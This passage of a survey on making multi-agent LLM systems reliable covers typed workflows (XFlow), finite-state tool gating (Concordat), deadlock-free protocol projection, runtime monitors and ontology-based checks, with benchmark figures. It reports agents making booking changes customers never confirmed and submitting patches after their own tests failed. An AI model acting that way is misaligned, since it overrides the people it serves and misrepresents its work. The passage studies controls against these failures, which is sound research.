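4. The rules for this value require human approval, so the run pauses. The manifest is visible to the person but not yet available to later stages as an approved fact.
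5. If the person approves, XFlow saves the manifest as committed. If the person refuses, XFlow marks it as invalid, and the workflow retries, revises or stops, depending on its rules.

XFlow also tracks whether computed values are up to date. If an agent revises the brief, anything calculated from the old version becomes stale until XFlow recalculates it. In the Adelaide claim, the payout agent could use the same records to see that the fraud agent had read the coverage agent's note before reporting a storm, so the two reports might not be independent.

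These steps provide places for checks, but the checks may be weak. The example declares the manifest only as a string, so step 3 would accept a manifest that lists the wrong files. An author can also let valid values commit automatically, in which case "storm" would become a committed fact within moments. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a schema verifies a message's shape but not its truth, because checking truth requires knowledge from outside the message.

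### What XFlow changed on three benchmarks

On τ³-bench, an agent serves simulated customers under a company's rules. Li and colleagues compared a plain agent with the same agent inside XFlow. They scored whether the agent completed the task and, separately, whether it followed the rules in the benchmark's policy documents. Each cell below gives the figure for the plain agent first, then the figure for the agent inside XFlow.

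| Model | Domain | Completed the task | Followed the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Retail | 65.5% → 63.2% | 96.5% → 100% | 63.2% → 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Airline | 61.2% → 62.0% | 91.8% → 100% | 56.2% → 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Telecom | 56.1% → 56.1% | 77.2% → 82.5% | 43.3% → 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Retail | 87.6% → 85.8% | 95.6% → 99.1% | 83.7% → 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Airline | 81.6% → 85.7% | 87.8% → 93.9% | 71.6% → 80.4% |
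| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Telecom | 99.1% → 100% | 63.7% → 100% | 63.1% → 100% |

Rule-following improved in every row, while task completion changed little. DeepSeek's telecom result is the most striking, because the plain agent completed almost every task but broke a rule in more than a third of them. The smaller differences deserve less weight, since the airline set has only about 50 tasks and DeepSeek's four-point gain in completion there amounts to two tasks.

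The compliance figures also depend on a strict reading of the rules. In one airline case, the plain agent asked a customer to confirm her date of birth before correcting her name. She said yes and added "Just update the name", and the agent did. Li and colleagues count this as a violation because she had confirmed her date of birth and not the change, though many people would take her reply as consent.

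The gains on the other two benchmarks were smaller. CorpusQA asks questions about very long collections of documents. Adding XFlow to XpandA, a system that retrieves and combines passages, raised accuracy from 59.3% to 61.7% with Qwen and from 74.8% to 75.7% with DeepSeek. On one question about cash used in investing, XpandA included Texas Instruments because its investing figure was large, even though the figure was positive, meaning the company had received cash. The XFlow version had the accounting rule in code and left the company out.

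On SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes real software bugs, XFlow raised DeepSeek's success rate from 77.4% to 79.8%. In one case, the agent without XFlow submitted a patch even though its own test had just failed. XFlow rejected the same kind of submission and sent the agent back to revise, and the second attempt solved the problem. Part of the gain may therefore come from giving the agent another try. XFlow was applied to a single agent on both this benchmark and τ³-bench, so these results are better evidence for rules on actions than for rules on messages between agents.

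### Withholding tools until they are legal

Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, applies a finite-state protocol to the tool calls of one agent. The protocol is a tuple

P = (S, A, s₀, F, δ)

S is the set of possible conversation states, A is the set of actions, s₀ is the starting state and F is the set of final states. For a state s and an action a, δ(s, a) gives the states that may come next. If δ(s, a) is undefined, the action is illegal in that state.

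For example, an agent that handles refunds can only verify the customer's identity in the starting state, which leads to "verified" or "denied". Once the customer is verified, the agent can propose a refund, which leads to "awaiting approval". From there, only a person can move the conversation to "refunded" or "denied".

Concordat checks a protocol when a developer defines it. The protocol must have at least one final state, and final states must allow no further actions. Every defined action must lead somewhere, every state must be reachable from the start, and every state must have a route to a final state. The last condition means a legal way to finish always exists, though the model might not take it. Concordat also checks new versions of an existing agent. If a developer extends the refund agent with an instant refund, Concordat rejects the new version and lists the steps that the instant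 refund skips.

On every turn, the software looks up the current state and shows the model only the tools allowed in that state. If the model calls any other tool, the tool doesn't run and the model gets an error message. In the first live run, the model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that produced it was no longer listed. Sikaroudi then added an explanation of the changing tool list to the prompt and a list of the currently allowed actions to every tool result.

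### Customers who refuse to say yes

Sikaroudi tested this on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, an earlier version of the same customer-service benchmark. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The protocol had two main states, "chatting" and "confirmed". The agent could look things up in both but could change bookings only in "confirmed". A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moved the conversation to "confirmed", and any other customer message moved it back.

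With cooperative customers, the standard Claude Haiku 5.5 agent never broke the rule. Sikaroudi then had the simulated customers resist the agent's first request for confirmation with replies like "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking". They said yes only if the agent asked again, so a careful agent could still complete every task.

| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks completed |
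|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

In one gpt-4.1 run, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights and gave the impatient reply. The standard agent created a new booking that nobody had asked for. The Concordat agent explained that it needed a clear yes, got one, and made the correct change.

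The Concordat agent's two zeros were guaranteed because the gate that withholds the tools and the metric that counts violations use the same test for "yes". The test is also crude, since it would accept "yes, but not that one". The informative results are how often the standard agent broke the rule and how little the gate reduced task success. Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of the flagged changes. In 47 cases, the customer had clearly not confirmed the change. In the other two, both from the same task, the customer had said "go ahead".

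Neither difference in completed tasks is statistically significant (p = 0.17 for Haiku and 0.80 for gpt-4.1), but samples this small could miss a modest loss. In 13 of the Haiku runs, only the standard agent succeeded, and in 11 of those the Concordat agent failed because it gave up and transferred the customer to a human. Sikaroudi then added instructions not to treat pushback as consent or as a reason to transfer. In the later gpt-4.1 runs, the Concordat agent transferred 7 customers, compared with 11 for the standard agent. The model changed along with the instructions, so the experiment can't show how much the instructions helped.

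The benchmark scores outcomes, so it missed most of the violations. In the first set of Haiku runs under pressure, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks but received full marks for 8 of them because the database ended up as expected. Outcome-based scoring also missed broken rules in the telecom result for XFlow.

Concordat intervenes less than the LangGraph version did in the insurance experiment. That version gave the model its instructions one step at a time and had the worse failure rate. In the airline test, the agent ran the conversation and looked things up freely, and the gate applied only to changes. This may explain why task success held up, although no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of restriction.

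### When a fixed order is too strict

A protocol that fixes the order of messages can forbid harmless behaviour. Chopra and colleagues give the example of a buyer who requests an item from a seller. After the request, the buyer may pay at any time, and the seller may ship at any time after learning of the request, so their messages may cross. A state machine that requires payment before shipment, or the reverse, needlessly rules this out.

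Their alternative, an information protocol, describes what each message needs and what it creates:

| Message | Needs | Creates |
|---|---|---|
| Request (buyer to seller) | Nothing | Order number, item |
| Shipment (seller to buyer) | Order number, item | Shipping status |
| Payment (buyer to seller) | Order number, item | Payment |

An agent may send a message once it has the information the message needs, as long as it doesn't already have the information the message would create. This rule fixes the sequence of messages only where one depends on another. For example, a buyer can't pay for an order that doesn't exist yet, but payment can come before or after shipment. Repeated messages are harmless because they add no information.

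Chopra and colleagues' tool, Tango, can check such a protocol before anyone builds the agents. It tests whether every run can finish and whether two messages could ever set the same value. The purchase protocol has 12 complete runs, but they differ only in the timing of independent events, so Tango has to examine just one. In a faulty version, the shipment message sets "payment" instead of the shipping status. Tango finds that no run can finish, because nothing sets the shipping status, and that the buyer and seller might both set the payment.

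At run time, software called an adapter gives each agent partly completed forms for the messages that are legal at that moment. The agent fills in some of the forms, and the adapter checks and sends the resulting messages. This resembles Concordat's withholding of tools, but it governs messages between agents. Chopra and colleagues designed it for conventional programs, but a language model could fill in the forms just as well.

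### One specification, several programs

When agents run at the same time, each can obey its own rules and still get stuck. Suppose an orchestrator waits for a review before finishing, but the planner has decided that no review is necessary and hasn't told the orchestrator. The orchestrator will wait forever for a message that never comes, which is called a deadlock.

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents ZipperGen, a system that prevents deadlocks by deriving a separate program for each agent from one specification that the developer writes for the whole group. The specification's notation comes from message sequence charts, a long-established standard for drawing communication protocols. Each participant has a vertical line, with time running downwards. Arrows between the lines are messages, and dots on a line are actions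 that the participant performs alone, such as a model call.

In one review workflow, a Planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs review. If so, it sends the plan to a human Reviewer, who sends a critique to the Orchestrator. Otherwise, the Planner records that it skipped the review. Either way, the Planner sends the plan to an Executor, which carries it out and sends the result to the Orchestrator. The Orchestrator then writes a summary.

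The decision about the review has an owner, the Planner, and no other participant can make it. The Orchestrator still has to know the outcome, because otherwise it can't tell whether to wait for a critique. It can't simply process messages as they arrive either, since the Executor may finish before the Reviewer has even opened the plan. ZipperGen therefore adds control messages that announce the decision. If B owns the decision, the set of participants who receive them is

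R = (L(P₁) ∪ L(P₂)) \ {B}

P₁ and P₂ are the two branches, and L(P) is the set of participants in a branch. The Planner, Reviewer and Orchestrator take part in P₁, and only the Planner takes part in P₂. Removing the owner, the Planner, leaves the Reviewer and the Orchestrator. The Executor does the same thing in both cases, so it doesn't need to be told which branch was chosen.

Projection is the step that turns the specification into separate programs. A message from X to Y becomes a "send" in X's program, a "receive" in Y's program and nothing in anyone else's. An action appears only in the program of the participant who performs it. Applied to the review workflow, this gives:

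| Participant | Program |
|---|---|
| Planner | Write the plan and decide whether it needs review. Announce the decision to the Reviewer and the Orchestrator. If the answer is yes, send the plan to the Reviewer; if no, record the skipped review. Send the plan to the Executor. |
| Reviewer | Wait for the decision. If the answer is yes, receive the plan, write a critique and send it to the Orchestrator. |
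| Executor | Receive the plan, carry it out and send the result to the Orchestrator. |
| Orchestrator | Wait for the decision. If the answer is yes, receive the critique. Receive the result and write the summary. |

Bollig and colleagues prove that these programs match the specification. The separate programs can carry out every run the specification allows, and every run they complete is one it allows, apart from the control messages. They also prove that the programs cannot deadlock, because any partial run can continue to a complete one. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified both results.

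The theorems assume that every loop eventually stops and every model call returns, so a model that never answers can still hold up the whole group. They also treat each model call as a black box that produces a value of the right type. In another of the paper's examples, two models exchange diagnoses until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds. ZipperGen guarantees that neither model will be left waiting for a message the other was never going to send, but the models can still persuade each other of the wrong diagnosis.

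The specification can also be badly designed. In the review workflow, the Executor starts work without waiting for the Reviewer, and the critique affects only the final summary. That is fine for drafting a report, but if the plan involves paying a claim, the Executor may pay it before the Reviewer objects. A developer who wants approval to come first has to write that order into the specification, and projection will then preserve it. Such a mistake is at least easier to see in one short specification of the whole workflow than in four separate programs.

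It is unclear how many real failures these guarantees would prevent. None of the 14 failure modes in MAST is a deadlock, though deadlocks may have been unlikely in the frameworks it was based on. The guarantees should be more useful when many agents work at the same time and wait for each other's results.

### Specifications that a model writes

In ZipperGen, a model can write a workflow for the task at hand, so a developer doesn't have to specify it in advance. The software checks, projects and runs the workflow, with the same guarantee against deadlock. Projection ensures that every message has a matching receiver, so the model doesn't have to. By default, the model can only arrange supplied actions in sequence, but a developer can also let it use branches and loops or define new actions. The generated workflow can't read the variables of the workflow that requested it, but its actions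 can still affect the outside world.

Bollig and colleagues tried this with a small arithmetic task. Models had to write a workflow that divided a calculation among three calculator agents, and the prompt said that the whole answer should be 0 if the calculation involved division by zero. Each model got ten runs, with up to eight attempts per run to produce a workflow that passed the checks.

GPT-4.1 passed the checks on the first attempt in all ten runs, but only six of its workflows gave the right answer. The other four treated just the division as 0 and returned −10. GPT-4.1 mini never passed on the first attempt but always passed within eight attempts. Nine of its ten workflows were correct. GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models never produced a valid workflow. Ten runs are too few to rank the models, all of which are now old, but the results show that a workflow can pass every structural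 check and still misinterpret the task.

### Rules about what has already happened

Some rules depend on the history of a run, not just its current state. For example, if a coding agent changes a patch after it passes its tests, the old test result should no longer justify merging it. A run-time monitor can enforce such a rule by checking the trace as it develops.

With several agents, the difficulty is deciding whose trace to check. An agent knows only what it has done and what has reached it through messages, directly or by way of other agents. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, extends ZipperGen with rules about exactly this knowledge, which he calls the agent's causal past. In his example, a TestRunner and a Security agent check a patch while a Committer decides whether to merge it. Part of the Committer's rule is

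@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S (status = passed))

The @ sign means "at the latest event of the TestRunner that the Committer knows about". S stands for "since", so φ S ψ holds if ψ was true at some point and φ has been true at every later event. Here, the tests must have passed, and since then they must not have failed or started again for another patch. Further checking after the pass doesn't break the rule. The rule also requires the test result to be for the patch the Committer is about to merge, and similar conditions apply to the Security agent. If the rule fails, the workflow can block the merge or ask a person to decide.

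The monitor can update "since" one event at a time, so it doesn't have to store the whole history. At each event, φ S ψ is true if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true at the previous event. Each agent keeps the latest truth values it knows for every other agent, with a counter showing how recent they are. It attaches this table to every message it sends, and the recipient keeps whichever entries are newer. Bollig proved in Lean that the monitor always computes the value that the rule's formal definition requires.

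That value reflects the information the Committer has, which may be out of date. Suppose the TestRunner reports a pass, then finds a failure, and the second report is still on its way when the Committer decides. The rule is still satisfied, so the Committer merges a patch in which the TestRunner has already found a failure. A monitor reading a central log of messages in the order they were sent would have blocked the merge. If a late report could cause serious damage, the builder can make the Committer request a final status and wait for the reply.

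The monitoring itself adds little overhead. For the merge rule with four agents, it took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. The added data grows with the number of agents, from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32 in a separate test.

Newer models can write such rules themselves, at least in simple cases. Bollig gave OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Astra, a plain-English description of a rule about whether a pass was still valid. All three runs produced a correct workflow. In one run, Codex first applied "since" to the wrong agent's history, then found the mistake by running tests it had written.

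## What does explicit knowledge add?

To detect that "storm" is the wrong cause, software needs something to compare it with, such as the electricity company's record of the outage. A knowledge base holds such material outside the model, in one or more of these forms:

| Form | Example for the Adelaide claim | What software can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The policy wording, the electricity company's outage notices | Find passages that resemble a question, which a model then has to interpret |
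| Knowledge graph (facts as subject, relation, object) | Outage 17, caused by, cable damage | Look up a fact, or follow links from one fact to the next |
| Ontology (kinds of things and how they can relate) | Cable damage is third-party damage, and nothing is both third-party damage and a weather event | Infer that outage 17 was not a weather event |
| Rules and constraints | Never pay automatically if a third party caused the loss | Allow or block an action |

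The simplest use of a knowledge base is to supply facts, as retrieval did in the debates that Pitre and colleagues ran. *GraphAgents* (Stewart, Hage and colleagues, 2026) combines retrieved text with a knowledge graph to look for substitutes for PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. One of its agents receives the five passages that best match its question, along with the part of the graph that a model built from those passages.

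Stored knowledge can also limit what an agent may do next. In *OGDA* (2026), a system for analysing large collections of mixed data files, the agent must select the relevant objects from an ontology before it opens any files, and its selection determines which files it can read. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026) describes a similar restriction for quantum chemistry, where a graph of permitted steps controls the calculation and the software calls a model only when a step needs judgement.

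Finally, a knowledge base can test what an agent has produced. Such a test takes several steps, and each of them can go wrong.

### One claim through a knowledge check

Suppose the coverage agent writes, "The storm cut the power to the house, so the policy covers the food." A check of the first half would go like this:

1. **Extract.** A model turns the sentence into a structured claim: power failure at the house, caused by, storm.
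2. **Link.** The software matches "power failure at the house" to outage 17 in the knowledge base, and "storm" to the category of weather events.
3. **Query or infer.** The recorded cause of outage 17 is cable damage. By the ontology, that makes it third-party damage and therefore not a weather event.
4. **Decide.** The software accepts a claim that the knowledge base supports, rejects one that it contradicts, and marks anything else as unknown. Here it rejects the claim.

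An error at any step can let a false claim through or block a true one:

| Step | How a false claim gets accepted | How a true claim gets rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | The model keeps only "the power failed", which is true | "The owner first blamed the storm" becomes "the storm caused the outage" |
| Link | The software picks a nearby outage that the storm did cause | An agent correctly blames the builder, but the software picks the nearby outage |
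| Query or infer | The record still contains the electricity company's first guess, "weather" | The same outdated record contradicts an agent that blames the builder |
| Decide | The software treats a missing record as support | The software treats a missing record as a contradiction |

The last row reflects two ways of reading a knowledge base. A closed-world reading treats anything missing from the knowledge base as false, while an open-world reading treats anything neither stated in it nor implied by it as unknown. OWL, the standard language for ontologies on the web, uses the open-world reading. If an OWL ontology has a rule that anything with a birth date is a person, and the data gives Dublin a birth date, a reasoner infers that Dublin is a person. It finds a contradiction only if the ontology also has a rule that no city is a person.

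*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) uses Dublin to show what such checks can and cannot do. The paper's agents answer questions by writing database queries, and the checks test whether each query fits the ontology. When asked when Dublin was founded, an agent looks up its birth date, and the check correctly flags the query. When asked for Dublin's population, the agent writes a correct query, but the check flags it because the ontology doesn't declare a "population" property. When asked who founded Dublin, the agent looks up people born there. That query passes because people can be born in cities and the check doesn't compare the query with the question.

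### A robot laboratory guided by logic

In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Cambridge, used stored knowledge to choose experiments for an automated laboratory. They started with about 60,000 facts about baker's yeast from public databases. Inductive logic programming, a method that searches facts for general rules, found 735 patterns in them. A regression then linked the patterns to amino acid levels measured in thousands of yeast strains, each missing one gene. This produced 1,933 hypotheses.

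One of the patterns matched yeast strains with low resistance to lithium. These strains tended to contain less of the amino acid arginine, so the hypothesis was that extra arginine would protect yeast from lithium.

The system used language models only after this stage. One GPT-4o agent explained a hypothesis and drafted several versions of an experiment, a second chose the best version, and a third turned it into a structured file. The system checked the file against the hypothesis and the laboratory's constraints, and regenerated it up to three times if it failed the check. After a person reviewed the plan for safety, robots prepared the samples, grew the yeast for 20 hours and processed it for chemical analysis.

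Each experiment measured how a nutrient changed the growth of yeast under a particular stress. The system also tested a control nutrient, usually one the regression had given no weight for that hypothesis.

| Nutrient and stress | Predicted effect on resistance | Observed effect | Specific to this nutrient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine, caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate, spermine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
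| Glutamate, formic acid | Lower | Higher | No |
| Glutamine, acetic acid | Higher | Lower | No |
| Lysine, high sugar | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Arginine, lithium | Higher | Unclear | No |
| Proline, lactic acid | Higher | Unclear | No |
| Aminoadipate, formic acid | Higher | Higher | Yes |
| Proline, formic acid | Lower | Unclear | No |

Eight of the nine hypotheses came from the knowledge base. Two of them predicted the direction of the effect correctly, three predicted it incorrectly, and three had no clear result. These are too few results to tell whether the predictions were better than chance. The ninth hypothesis, about aminoadipate, came from measurements in an earlier formic acid experiment and was correct. Some of the incorrect predictions still led to interesting findings, such as lysine's protection against high sugar.

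The last row needed no new experiment because proline had already served as a control in the aminoadipate experiment. A query found this in the graph database, where the system stores every hypothesis, plan and result, including failures.

Brunnsåker and colleagues say that the logical scaffold makes automated research more coherent and reliable, but their laboratory results compare nutrients with control nutrients, not agents with and without the scaffold. They found that the models struggled with hypotheses that combined several conditions, sometimes getting the direction of an effect wrong. That difficulty is a reason to leave the logic to other software, but it doesn't show that the scaffold picks better experiments than a model would.

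### One graph, two ways of working

*SciAgents* (Ghafarollahi and Buehler, 2024) uses a knowledge graph as a source of ideas. According to MIT's *Need a research hypothesis?* (2024), a model built the graph from about 1,000 papers on biological materials. The system gives a team of agents a path between two concepts in the graph. An Ontologist defines the concepts and their relations, one Scientist drafts a research proposal, a second expands it, and a Critic looks for weaknesses.

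Given the terms "silk" and "energy-intensive", the team proposed combining silk with pigments from dandelions. It predicted that the material would be stronger than ordinary silk materials and take less energy to process. These are a model's predictions, and Buehler leaves laboratory work until the very end.

Ghafarollahi and Buehler built two versions of the system on the same graph. One runs the agents in a pre-programmed order for consistency and reliability. The other adapts the order as the research develops, and adds a Planner and an Assistant that checks whether an idea is new. A builder can therefore use stored knowledge without fixing the steps in advance. However, comparing the two versions would not isolate the effect of a fixed order, because the flexible one also has extra agents and a novelty check.

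AISAC, a system from Argonne National Laboratory, combines flexible planning with strict limits on access to knowledge. Bhattacharya and Som (2025) describe a router that answers simple requests itself and sends complex ones to a planner, which can divide the task and delegate parts of it to other agents. Only "helper" agents, not the planner, can search documents or call tools, and each helper can use only the document collections and tools assigned to it. The software also limits the number of delegation levels.

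Argonne uses AISAC for work on combustion, materials and the safety of energy processes. Bhattacharya and Som evaluated the system's structural properties, such as whether people can trace what it did, and left tests of task success to future work. AISAC is an example of how to control access to knowledge, but it provides no evidence yet that the controls improve the answers.

### What happens when the knowledge is removed?

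The best way to measure what stored knowledge contributes is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and keeps everything else the same. Some published ablations remove too much at once. Stewart and colleagues, for example, found that their full pipeline did better than a single prompt, but the single prompt lacked both the graph and the division into agents and steps.

Orzechowski and colleagues isolated the effect of an ontology more cleanly. They had seven models answer 210 questions about UniProt, a public database of proteins, three times each. The models had no ontology, the one UniProt's experts publish, or one derived automatically from the data. The derived ontology lists which relations link which kinds of things in the data, leaving out combinations that occur fewer than five times.

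| Model | Accuracy with no ontology | With the experts' ontology | With the data-derived ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95.6% | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.7% | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80.8% | 79.7% | 80.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 82.4% | 86.5% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.2% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 15.7% | 44.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.6% | 5.9% | 9.0% |

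The ontology helped Gemma a lot, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Coder modestly, and the other models little or not at all. Haiku did slightly worse with either ontology. Sonnet and Haiku had little room to improve, since they could explore the database with queries and answered more than 95% of the questions correctly without an ontology.

Models may also know public databases from their training. Orzechowski and colleagues replaced all the names in a copy of Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, with meaningless codes. Without an ontology, this lowered Sonnet's accuracy by 28 points and Qwen3.8's by 62. Tests on well-known databases could therefore understate the value of an ontology for unfamiliar data. But a database doesn't have to be public for models to do well without an ontology. Five of the models answered at least 93% of questions about a private database correctly without one.

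The kind of knowledge also matters. *EvoOntology* (2026) tested data-analysis agents with parts of an ontology removed one at a time, averaging the results over four models. Removing the mappings from terms to database columns lowered the score by 13.4 points, and removing the queries that let agents check the actual values lowered it by 8.7. Removing constraints lowered it by 3.5 points, and removing relations between terms lowered it by 2.1. The agents therefore benefited more from knowing where to find data and how to check it than from abstract statements about how concepts relate.

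*Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (2026) also includes reusable functions in its knowledge base, such as a procedure that checks a business rule. Removing these functions hurt performance on three benchmarks, even though agents could still use the graph. Some of the benefit attributed to knowledge may therefore come from ready-made code.

The effect can be larger in narrower tasks. *Ontology-Enhanced Knowledge Graph Completion using Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model can judge if a proposed fact belongs in a graph, and reports that ontological knowledge influenced the results by 15.77% to 20.08%. This task is much closer to what an ontology describes than most agents' work is, and it did not involve choosing a series of actions.

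### How often is the check itself wrong?

An ontology that helps an agent find answers may still be a poor tool for checking them. Orzechowski and colleagues tested this on answers that the seven models gave without an ontology. Of these, 3,383 included a query that the software could check, and 15.5% of those answers were wrong. A flagged agent got one chance to reconsider.

| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Flags that were right | Answers fixed / spoiled by the retry |
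|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag a query that returns nothing | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81.3% | 2 / 0 |
| Experts' ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% | 28 / 5 |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% | 3 / 1 |
| A language model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31.3% | 40 / 83 |

Flagging answers at random would have been right 15.5% of the time, so the experts' ontology was barely better than chance. The share of flags that are right depends on how often the agent is wrong:

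precision = cw / (cw + f(1 − w))

Here, w is the share of answers that are wrong, c is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, and f is the share of correct answers that it flags. With the experts' ontology, precision is 17% when 15.5% of answers are wrong, but it would be 53% with the same c and f if half were wrong. A check with a constant false-alarm rate f therefore becomes less useful as agents improve.

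The experts' ontology flagged about 480 correct answers as errors, but the agents changed only five of them to wrong ones. The model judge caught more errors, but its flags led the agents to spoil twice as many answers as they fixed, perhaps because its objections were more persuasive.

Two annotators examined 32 of the cases in which the experts' ontology flagged a correct answer, and they agreed on the cause in 28. In 17 of those, the query used a term that the ontology didn't declare, and in the other 11, the check applied a closed-world reading.

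The annotators also looked at 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged. Most came from queries that followed the wrong links through the graph or applied the wrong filter. An ontology can't detect these errors, because the query would be valid for a different question. When Orzechowski and colleagues planted 245 errors that changed only a query's meaning, for example by replacing a minimum with a maximum, neither the experts' ontology nor the data-derived one caught any of them. The model judge, which also had the question as input, caught all 41 that it checked.

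The check also catches a smaller share of wrong answers when the agent has already read the same ontology. The share caught by the experts' ontology was 14 points lower when agents had that ontology in their prompt than when they had the data-derived one. Using different ontologies for the prompt and the check should therefore work better, but with the data-derived ontology in the prompt and the experts' ontology as the check, a retry raised accuracy on UniProt by an average of only 1.0 point. On a corporate database, the same arrangement lowered Qwen3.8's accuracy by 3.8 points.

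The check did somewhat better on hard questions. Sonnet answered only 12% of the human-written questions about UniProt correctly, and on those questions the flags from the experts' ontology were right 8.7 percentage points more often than random flags. On similar questions about Rhea, the ontology's flags were no better than random.

These results look much worse than those for the rules in XFlow and Concordat, but the rules are of different kinds. "Get a yes before changing a booking" is the airline's requirement, so an agent that breaks it is wrong by definition. An ontology describes how its editors expected the data to look, so when a query doesn't fit, the mistake may be in the ontology.

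### Who writes the knowledge down?

Expert systems, a leading approach to AI in the 1970s and 1980s, reasoned with rules that engineers worked out with human specialists. Getting knowledge from the specialists took so long that Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's pioneers, called it a bottleneck. The rules also left out cases that nobody had thought of and became outdated as products and practices changed. These problems are a separate objection from the argument that general learning beats built-in knowledge, because they apply even where the knowledge would help.

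Building an ontology by hand is still laborious. *A dynamic knowledge graph approach to distributed self-driving laboratories* describes an iterative process in which developers study existing software and data formats, consult experts, and test whether the ontology can answer a list of questions.

Orzechowski and colleagues found that published ontologies can also be incomplete or disagree with their own data. Rhea's ontology leaves out four properties that the data uses at least 15,000 times each. UniProt's ontology defines a certain value as a decimal number, but all 139 recorded values are integers. In the private database, 94% of the facts use a name that differs from the ontology's. After an expert spent three hours matching 115 terms, the checks flagged even more correct answers, up from 56–73% to 70–85%, depending on the model.

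Keeping knowledge current also involves a trade-off. AISAC never updates its document indexes on its own, so users always know what the agents can search. Bhattacharya and Som concede that this is inconvenient when documents change often. It also means agents may keep working from an old policy until someone updates the index.

The modern reply is that language models can do much of this work. The cost has fallen, since Claude Opus 5.5 wrote each of its UniProt ontologies from a summary of the data for less than a dollar. For three of them, Orzechowski and colleagues disguised the names in the summary so that the model could not recall the published ontology. In a controlled test, these three flagged about 1% of correct queries, compared with 15% for the experts' ontology. However, they caught only 5% of the agents' real errors.

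Opus also added little of its own to these ontologies. The ontologies kept 87–90% of the data-derived ontology's statements about which kinds of things each property can link, and added no new statements of this type. Opus added between 73 and 759 statements that two kinds of things never overlap, but none of these caught anything that the other statements had missed.

Quality also varied a lot between attempts. With the real names visible, Opus wrote three more ontologies, which flagged 1%, 6% and 29% of correct queries. Ontologies by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8 flagged about 60% on average. *EvoOntology* likewise found that different models developed different ontologies from the same starting point. So although a model can write an ontology easily, someone still needs a set of correct answers to check its quality.

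An ontology derived from data avoids most false alarms because it permits whatever the data already contains, but it therefore also permits the data's mistakes. If an insurer has mistakenly filed five cut cables under "storm", that combination is frequent enough for the ontology to permit it.

These error rates are for ontologies that models wrote from a tidy summary. A model that extracts facts from papers, as one did for SciAgents, can misread the text. Mistakes also compound along a path of links, as they do over the steps of a task.

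Tracing facts to their sources makes such mistakes easier to find. In GraphAgents, every link in the PFAS graph records the passage it came from. *BioKGBench* (2024) describes agents that look for errors in a biomedical knowledge graph. One agent retrieves a fact from the graph, another compares it with other sources, and a leader makes the final decision.

*Bridging data and discovery*, a survey of knowledge graphs in science, describes how agents could maintain a graph as they work. An agent might propose an alloy, simulate its stability, add the predicted properties to the graph and use them to choose the next experiment. Unless the graph marks those properties as predictions, later agents could mistake them for measurements, just as the payout agent mistook "storm" for an established fact. The Chalmers system avoids this problem by storing each hypothesis separately from the experimental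 data that supports or contradicts it.

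## How much reliability can checking and voting buy?

A few numbers determine how much a check on an agent's work is worth. If a step succeeds with probability r, and a fraction v of its errors get caught and repaired, the step succeeds with probability

r + (1 − r)v

With r = 0.95 and v = 0.8, this comes to 0.99. A chain of 20 such steps then succeeds 82% of the time instead of 36%.

Real checks fall short of this in two ways. Some repairs fail, so v is really the share of errors the verifier catches, c, multiplied by the share of those that the repair fixes, g. The verifier also rejects a share f of the correct outputs, and the agent spoils a share h of these when it tries to fix them. The probability of success becomes

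r + (1 − r)cg − rfh

| Verifier and repair | One step | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 95% | 36% |
| Catches 80% of errors, and every repair works | 99% | 82% |
| Half the repairs fail | 97% | 54% |
| It also rejects 10% of correct outputs, and the agent spoils 1 in 10 of those | 96% | 45% |
| The agent spoils 3 in 10 of those | 94% | 30% |

The system in the last row would do better with no verifier. Its correct outputs outnumber its errors by 19 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate affects more outputs than a high detection rate does. False alarms also cost money even when they do no damage, since about 70% of the repairs in the last two rows are attempted on outputs that were already correct. False alarms are why the model judge that Orzechowski and colleagues tested did more harm than good.

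### Why repairs fail

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, using Claude to annotate each run. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, and none of the responses to these flags removed the error.

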